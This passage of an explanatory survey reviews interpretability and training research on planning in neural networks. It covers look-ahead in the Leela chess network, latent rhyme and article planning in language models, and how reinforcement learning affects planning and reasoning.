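In the second test, Jenner and colleagues looked for the route that this information takes. They patched the output of each attention head in turn, and one head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In the knight puzzle, the relevant weight in this head is the one that moves information from h4 to g6. The corresponding weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. The head therefore carries information from a later move back to an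 earlier one, though in most puzzles setting the weight to zero had a smaller effect.

This result depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, as happens on g6. In the remaining 17%, the other 4,095 weights mattered more than that single weight.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, blocking what these rook heads carry out of h4 should hide the checkmate. The researchers ran this test on puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move. Blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This is their best evidence that the network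 computes the consequences of a future move. A head that passes on which squares a rook on h4 would attack is predicting something about a position that hasn't occurred yet, even if it does so by a fixed rule.

The third test was a probe. Given the square of the first move, g6, the probe scores every square $y$ as a possible target of the third move, using the form

$$h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{g6}$$

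where $h$ stands for the activations at a square and $U$ and $V$ are learned. Attention heads compute their weights in much the same way, so the probe looks for the kind of link that L12H12 uses. For the knight puzzle the right answer is h4, and a second probe then has to name d4 as the rook's starting square. After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

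The 92% figure applies only to forced lines in puzzles that Leela solves. An ordinary position with several reasonable replies may have no single third move to find. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and neither the probe nor the patching can show how often it does.

### Further ahead, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tests to the player's later moves in longer puzzles. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network considers up to seven moves, with the seventh near its limit, but the evidence is much stronger for the fifth move than for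 the seventh.

How the network does this varies greatly with the position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the player's next move landed elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in those that didn't.

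The same pattern of squares seems to trigger the same mechanism at different depths. If the opponent's second reply captures on the square of the third move, L12H12 tends to carry information from the fifth move instead, though at least one type of five-move puzzle didn't fit this account. Reusing a mechanism at several depths is more general than storing a separate rule for each, but a general search routine would presumably depend much less on whether two moves share a square. The network may have learned tactical patterns that each include a little look-ahead. Cruz acknowledges that these tests can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

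Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line in each puzzle, but planning as Bush and colleagues define it also requires the network to evaluate its plans. Cruz therefore looked for positions in which Leela assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and predicted a different three-move line for each. Cruz also applied several other conditions, and only about 600 of roughly four million puzzles met them all. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

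This is good evidence that the network represents two lines at once, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so weakening the support for one first move automatically raises the probability of the others. L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line without mixing the two. Each line may simply add support to its own first move, and the network then outputs the move with the most support.

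The network would be planning in a simple form if that support depended on how good the position at the end of each line was, but neither study shows that it does. A test could keep both lines intact but change how much the first one wins, say from a rook to a pawn, with the difference appearing only at the last move. If the network is planning, its preference between the lines should shift with the size of the gain. Until someone finds such a shift, "look-ahead" describes Leela better than "planning".

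Cruz also hand-built a position with two ways to force checkmate on the third move. Leela played neither, although L12H12 still attended weakly to the squares of both.

### Solutions found and then dropped

Sandmann and colleagues show that such failures are common. Their method, the logit lens, cuts the network off after a given layer (numbered 0 to 14) and passes that layer's output through the usual policy head to get a complete set of move probabilities. In a tournament among these cut-off versions, the rating rose from 1,117 after layer 11 to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network.

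The correct move in a puzzle is sometimes the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. In one such case, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, a sacrifice. The network instead moves the queen back to c8:

| Network cut off after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
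| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The queen capture already has the highest probability after layer 0, which can hardly be the result of look-ahead. Early layers tend to give captures higher probability, and this capture happens to be right. But its probability jumps in layer 12, which contains the attention head L12H12. When Sandmann and colleagues cut that head's link from the third move to the first, the capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was supporting the right move, even though the final output ranked a different move higher.

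To see how often this happens, they applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues but kept the puzzles whose solution the network had found in an earlier layer and then lost. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. This produced 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. Leela networks of other sizes also find solutions and then lose them.

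All three of Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and cutting the one link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. It is less certain that look-ahead had produced the solution in the earlier layer. Among 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move still ranked first after layer 13, cutting the link displaced that move in 29.9%. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can take other routes, but simpler preferences may have produced some of the remaining solutions, as they did at first with the queen capture.

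Jenner and colleagues studied only solved puzzles, which excluded every case in which the network looks ahead correctly and then plays something else. This was reasonable, because in a failed puzzle it is hard to know which line to look for. But in their sample the line they decoded always agreed with Leela's move, so the agreement could not show that one determined the other. In the forgotten puzzles, the internal evidence is much the same but Leela plays a different move, so a researcher who saw only the results of the three tests could not reliably predict its move.

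### What overrides the solution

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To measure this, they used hand-written scoring terms from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which cover features such as each side's king safety and threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own side.

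The researchers then worked out which direction in the activations would reduce the weight on countering the opponent's threats, and shifted layer 13's activations in that direction. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The change that worked best on that set led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped far less.

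That is strong evidence that a preference the researchers can shift affects whether the network plays the solution it has computed. It doesn't establish that the preference is specifically about safety. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change can't only be restoring lost solutions. It may make the network more likely to play forcing moves of all kinds, which helps in puzzles because the answer is so often a sacrifice. Positions where a tempting sacrifice loses would be a better test of what the change does.

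The preference against sacrifices is probably useful in most games. The last layer adds about 600 rating points, even though the override in most forgotten puzzles also happens there, in the step after its attention heads. A network trained on many unsound sacrifices may play better overall by avoiding them, even if it then misses the rare sound one.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training targets would have favored the wrong move. They ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the solution. So the policy imitates the search imperfectly, and it does worst where a general habit conflicts with what happens in a particular line. With enough search, the full engine recovers the forgotten solutions. In the queen puzzle, the value head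 gave Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it, so the search only needs to try the move to get a high value for it.

Look-ahead contributes to Leela's choice of move but does not settle it. Even the queen puzzle meets the third condition for planning, that plans influence action, because cutting the link made the right move even less likely. But influence can be too weak to change the outcome, so showing that an algorithm exists and has effects does not tell us how often it determines what the agent does. Finding that out requires including cases where the agent fails. This is less of a problem for the Sokoban studies, because Bush and colleagues trained their probes on what the agent went on to do, right or wrong, while Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on the correct line. If the Sokoban network had formed a plan and then ignored it, that would have counted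 against the probe.

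## Planning inside language models before they write

Leela's network finishes its work on a position when it picks a move, whereas a language model has to continue from what it has just written. For each token, it runs its whole network once, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and starts again with the longer text. When writing a rhyming line of verse, it could improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also choose a rhyme before the line begins and write towards it, because attention heads can read the activations from earlier tokens.

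Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond mainly to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" and the words before it changed too. In 25 other poems, they injected features for an unrelated word, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders can't repeat the work because Claude's weights are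 private.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this kind of result into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. it causes the model to output that word or concept later on, beyond the very next token (forward planning);
2. it causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning).

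In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This meets the first condition but not the second, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was. Even the first condition is stricter than requiring a successful probe. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting doesn't require a plan.

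This definition is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. A model that settles on one word and prepares for it without comparing alternatives meets both conditions, but the Sokoban definition would count this only as look-ahead.

### "An accountant", step by step

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". The prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example to show the pattern. The right article is "an" only because the noun will be "accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article.

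To trace where the article comes from, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce part of each layer's computation with a long list of features, most of them zero on any given input. They then calculated how strongly each feature raises the others and the output. In the 14-billion-parameter (14B) version of the open model Qwen-3, the chain at the word "is" runs as follows:

1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
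2. These activate features that make the model more likely to output "accountant" or its beginning, "acc".
3. Those features activate others that favour the matching article, "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested the chain by changing the noun features. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because "a" is the default, which a model can choose without information about the noun.

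Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, with no intermediate step, by repeating the test with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that they depend largely on intermediate features. Because the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, they also used a second task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Features for the number, such as "1", worked in a similar way, and "is 1" is much less plausible as a single word. Both tasks require the model to look only one word beyond the next.

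The ability increased with model size. Of the 458 article cases, 353 need "a", and all five models from 0.6B to 14B did well on those. On the 105 that need "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models were in between, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time. The small models could work out the answer when they reached it, but didn't use it to choose the word before. In the counting task, for example, they wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

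The 4B and 8B models had part of the mechanism for planning. Boosting their noun features corrected many of their errors, and far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. But even the larger models planned only in some cases. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few noun features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each common construction and have no general planning mechanism.

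### Rhymes in Qwen-3

A couplet requires the model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. In the successful rhymes they traced, the model usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then directed attention back to the end of the first line. This retrieved the rhyming sound, and the model picked a word to match.

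Hanna and Ameisen then altered the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, weakening the original sound and adding one from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the sound stored there does influence a word several tokens later. The words in between changed too. To test whether those changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the model complete each one while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often after both, so the altered wording didn't help. They conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward in couplets but does little backward planning.

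There were exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary prose, the model sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that included the target word and adapted to it.

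Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the original carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but the features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Gemma-2-2B seems to have rhymed without the kind of plan that Claude apparently used, so a rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

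### Information that is present but unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes to look for a planned rhyme at the line break in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. On ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probing alone would therefore suggest that all three families plan their rhymes.

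Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model continued the "fright" version, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" version, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of replacing the activations in every layer.

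| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In 13 of the 14 models tested, changing the representation at the line break had almost no effect. The probe could read the rhyme there, but later computation did not depend on it, and the model still got the rhyme from the word "fright" itself. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may hold a copy of the sound only because its attention heads look at the preceding word.

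In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, replacing the rhyme word's activations in early layers changes the rhyme. This largely stops working around layer 30, where replacing the line break's activations starts to work. The effect at the line break peaks at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they changed only what these heads carry from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of the lines switched rhyme, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

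These figures come from only five pairs of lines, and the plausible range for the 63% is 48% to 78%. The test counted only the final rhyme, so it is evidence about forward planning, not about whether the model prepares the words in between. A zero at the line break shows that the probe's success there was no evidence of a plan. A model with a zero there may still plan rather than improvise, since it could use the copy at the rhyme word.

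The same gap appears outside poetry. Hanna and Ameisen repeated a kind of experiment whose results earlier researchers had interpreted as planning. A model reads the first sentence of a story and has to continue with a sentence that introduces an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The wording before the animal didn't require planning either. For example, one model wrote of a "small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

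### Is implicit planning universal?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a much more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning, their term for latent planning, a universal mechanism. They average a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtract that from the average for another rhyme, and add 1.5 times the difference at a single token.

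They agree with Ma and Rui on the location of the rhyme. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a related failure from injecting features for a particular word. In one Gemma model, injecting them at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the effect did not last to the end of the line, where a planned rhyme word would appear.

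The intervention's success at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because changing the activations there is much like changing that word. A model that did not plan, and used the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would change its rhyme just as readily.

Maar and colleagues test backward planning better by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model complete what is left. If a planned rhyme shaped the second line, its remaining words should lead towards that rhyme even without the first line. They did so more often than chance in all 23 models. When the researchers had steered the model towards a new rhyme, the remaining words favoured the new rhyme about as strongly. For example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to rhyme with "wing", and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards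 "-ight".

This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the altered wording gave the new rhyme no advantage. Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme signal and measured the wording alone, so their test should be more sensitive. But their test removes only the last word, and "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". A model could pass the test by planning two or three words ahead, as Qwen-3 seems to do with "in the night".

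A closer look at Gemma2 9B supports this reading. Two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually had an effect only towards the end of the line. The target also seems to be a sound more often than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a model between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they could shift the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

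The two teams also differ on how large a model has to be to plan. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, such as from "an eye" to "a heart", and the article changed with the noun in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models chose the right article without steering, and only their largest model did so reliably. A 1B model may therefore have a weak link between noun and article that steering can reveal but that rarely determines what it writes. Alternatively, the steering may have changed the article directly, because the questions used to calculate it differed in both noun and article.

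### Short horizons and convenient targets

All of these plans are very short. Models look one word beyond the next in the article tests and about eight tokens ahead in the couplets. Nainani and colleagues found a slightly longer distance in code. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort pairs by their second element, which has the index 1 in Python. A feature favouring "1" was active eleven tokens before that number appeared in the model's code. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. This is reasonable evidence of look-ahead, though the missing "1" adds little, because closing the bracket left no place for it. Across 60 programming tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

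The researchers chose these tasks because they knew what to look for. A couplet has to end in a certain sound, and "an" has to precede a vowel sound. When a model works through a long repair to a program, there is no single target word for researchers to look for. Researchers therefore don't know how often models plan in ordinary writing. The open models were also fairly small, and most measures improved with size, so a larger model may plan further ahead than they do.

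None of the studies shows that reinforcement learning produced the ability to plan. Maar and colleagues found higher scores in models tuned to follow instructions, but such tuning can combine several methods. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B already planned in code before this tuning, though less successfully. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the untuned Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" and worse at choosing "is".

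Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training by reward may encourage planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one token. A model trained by reward on its own writing has to continue from the "a". They did not test this hypothesis.

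## What reinforcement learning adds to planning in language models

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to plan by comparing the same model before and after training. Most of these comparisons measure what the model writes and how often it succeeds, not its activations, so they are mainly evidence about planning in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. They provide less evidence about latent planning, which takes place in the activations and may be how a model prepares a rhyme.

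### Longer reasoning from a reward for right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pretrained model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate worked examples. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, but did not score the reasoning itself.

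The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times (16 here) and compares the rewards. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their scores don't differ, so the model can learn from this reward only if it already succeeds occasionally.

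During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout, and it more often checked its steps, backtracked and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment".

DeepSeek already prompted R1-Zero to reason before answering, so the chain of thought didn't originate in training. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit. DeepSeek also trained the later R1 on thousands of curated examples, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what reward alone does.

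### New, or already in the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't create new reasoning abilities. Its evidence comes from comparing pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, for trained models and their base models. Across several model families and training methods, the trained models scored higher when $k$ was small but lower when $k$ was large.

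Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the easier one.

The paper also reports that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and concludes that the base model limits what reward training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, did add new reasoning patterns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reward training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

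The crossover in pass@k is good evidence that training narrows what a model tries, but weaker evidence of a fixed limit on what training can add. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so whether a solution was "already there" is a matter of degree. With hundreds of attempts, some correct numerical answers may come from faulty reasoning. An agent that finds the right approach once in 50 attempts also can't use it unless it can tell which attempt was right.

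Both sides can accept that reinforcement learning makes a model check its work and reconsider its approach more often. This fits Hanna and Corrado's theory of thought MDPs, in which reinforcement learning favors thinking only if the initial policy already contains a behavior worth switching to.

### Learning routes on a small graph

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a planning problem simple enough to prove results about. A model reads a start node and a target node, then writes a path from one to the other through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. In the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, for instance, each node is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move.

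Take a graph with the links A→B, B→T, A→C, C→E, E→T, A→D and D→F. Two routes lead from A to T, one through B and one through C and E. D leads only to F, a dead end. Suppose the model first learns by imitation from the paths A–B–T, C–E, E–T and A–D–F.

Wang, Shen and colleagues assume that the model's choice depends only on the target and the current node, which was roughly true of the networks they trained. Under this assumption, they prove that the best solution for imitation is to choose each next node as often as the training examples do for the same target and current node. At A with target T, the model chooses B, as the example did. There is no example at C with target T, so any output there fits the training data equally well. The data contain both C→E and E→T, but imitation doesn't make the model combine them into a path from C to T.

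With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, is equivalent to imitating the correct paths that the model has just produced. The benefit comes from these new examples. If the model happens to try A–C–E–T, the path earns a reward, and the model now has an example of what to do at C when the target is T. It can then find a path from C to T, although it never trained on that pair.

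The same process also reduces the variety of the model's paths. At A, both B and C are correct next nodes. Once all the model's paths are valid, each one earns a reward, so training makes whichever node the model happened to choose more likely. The updates toward B and C cancel out on average, but chance moves the probabilities away from an even split, and training doesn't correct this. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, on average, the distance from an even split never shrinks.

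The experiments used a one-layer transformer on a 100-node graph. Further imitation training lowered accuracy on new pairs of start and target nodes, while policy gradient raised it. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the model ended up with only one path per pair, and accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. For example, a model that had learned only the path A–B–T would have few alternatives if the link from A to B were removed.

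This loss of variety could explain the crossover in pass@k, since a model with one approach per problem gains little from more attempts. The match with GRPO isn't exact, because when all 16 answers to a question are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and the drift on that question should stop. Variety may already have fallen by then, though.

The usual remedy is a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from the base model. A node's final probability is then proportional to

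$$q_{\text{base}} \times e^{p/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{base}}$ is its probability in the base model and $p$ is the chance that choosing it leads to a valid path. Suppose the base model gives 1% to a node that always leads to the target and 99% to one that never does. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the good node reaches only about 7%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it reaches more than 99%. A strong penalty therefore preserves variety but also preserves the base model's mistakes. DeepSeek used a very weak penalty and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its base.

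Q-learning, which stores a value for each choice, can keep both routes. Wang, Shen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and took away 1 for any step that didn't follow a link. At A with target T, the values become:

| Next node | Linked from A | Can reach T | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes | 1 |
| C | yes | yes | 1 |
| D | yes | no | 0 |
| E | no | yes | 0 |
| F | no | no | −1 |

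D has a value of 0 because the model can still make a forbidden jump from there to T, which brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. B and C have equal values, so training doesn't favor one over the other. In the experiments, this method did much better than policy gradient on new pairs, and it could also learn from paths that an older version of the model had produced.

Q-learning failed almost completely when the only reward was for a valid path at the end. A forbidden jump then brings no immediate penalty, so every node gets the same value as the best node it could jump to, and all the values become equal. Q-learning therefore needs something that checks each step. Such checks are easy on a graph but much harder for a proof or a web task.

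Under the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, what Wang, Shen and colleagues call planning is closer to cached behaviour. The trained network looks up a next node for each combination of target and current node, much like the agent with the table at the fork, and reward improved what it had stored. The model has no chain of thought, so the results don't show what reward does to a model that can write out and compare routes.

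### Execution first, then strategy

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed eight language and vision-language models through reinforcement learning and divided their chains of thought into planning tokens and execution tokens. Planning tokens are those in stock phrases such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, the researchers grouped three- to five-word sequences by meaning and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted all other tokens, including arithmetic, as execution tokens.

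Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. After their certainty levelled off, the variety of planning phrases kept growing, along with accuracy and response length. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that models first learn to carry out steps reliably and then improve mainly by exploring strategies. In some stronger models the first phase was short or absent, presumably because they could already calculate reliably.

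A stock phrase is a poor measure of planning, because a model can write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat itself. Longer responses also leave more room for varied phrases. The error analysis, in which GPT-4o sorted failed solutions by cause, is somewhat better evidence. Strategy errors fell more than other errors in all the models shown, but this result depends on GPT-4o correctly identifying why each solution failed.

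They also changed GRPO to favour the planning tokens, using

$$A' = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

for those tokens only. A planning phrase in a successful answer gets 1.2 times the usual credit, and one in a failed answer gets 0.8 times the usual penalty. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.4% before training, 68.5% after ordinary GRPO and 73.1% after the modified version. With Llama-3.1-8B, the change made little difference and lowered two of six scores. The phrases do seem to matter for Qwen, but boosting an equal number of other common phrases would be a better test of whether their strategic content is the reason.

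### Rewards for long sequences of actions

An agent working on a website may click and type many times before it gets any reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add rewards along the way. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-pro, writes a list of milestones for each task, such as opening the to-do page and then opening the first item. A second network learns to estimate progress $P$ from 0 to 1, and each step earns an extra reward proportional to the change:

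$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

Because progress lost counts against the agent, it can't collect extra reward by going in circles.

This method raised the success rate of the open model Gemma3-12B from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites such as shops, maps and a code host. Imitation of successful examples alone raised it to 30.9%, and reward training without milestones reached about 35%. Imitation therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, and milestones for about eight percentage points.

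Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, found a similar division on a much longer task, in which the model had to reproduce the experiments in a research paper. They first trained a 106-billion-parameter model on thousands of runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cut into overlapping pieces that fit the model's context window. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six.

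| Stage of training | Gemma3-12B, WebArena-Lite | KLong, PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent training | 6.4% | 38.6 |
| After imitation | 30.9% | 55.9 |
| After reward training | 43.0% | 62.6 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for 6.7 points of KLong's 24-point improvement. Imitation learning accounted for the rest and also taught the model to persist, raising its average run from 115 turns to 733. On other benchmarks, the gains from reinforcement learning were small enough to be due to chance. The model completed 314 of 500 software repairs instead of 304, and 8 of 48 terminal tasks instead of 7.

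Some of the agent's persistence also came from its scaffold rather than its weights, because Liu and colleagues made it read the whole paper and disabled the command for ending the task early. Wang, Gooding and colleagues measured the effect of adding a planner without any training. They gave Gemini-2.5-pro a checklist of subgoals and had it review its progress at each step. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, a larger gain than milestone rewards gave Gemma over ordinary reward training.

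### Subgoals that appear before reward

Models may also learn the parts of a long plan before any training on rewards. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the agent's current destination.

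In the grid model, the researchers could nevertheless identify the current subgoal from the activations with a linear probe. They then trained a small controller for each subgoal to change the activations halfway through the network. When they switched on the controllers one after another, the agent went to the matching places, even in longer sequences and new orders. The internal subgoals therefore controlled many individual actions.

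The models lacked a way to find new orders of subgoals by trial and error. Choosing one action at a time, they completed the harder tasks about once in a million attempts. With GRPO using groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success, and GRPO never learned the tasks in the experiments. Kobayashi and colleagues solved them by training another network to discover, without labels, the subgoals and when to switch between them, then applying reward to the choice of subgoal instead of the choice of action.

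The gain comes from a smaller search, because the agent has to choose only a few subgoals per task, compared with many single moves. The agent could still be learning a fixed order of subgoals for each task without comparing alternatives, and the agents tested were not language models. But the experiment shows that an agent can learn extended behaviours by imitation and learn from reward how to combine them.

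### Does a written plan govern what follows?

A written plan meets the third condition for planning only if a different plan would have led to different actions. Training on final answers doesn't ensure this. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a plan the model ignored gets as much credit as one it followed.

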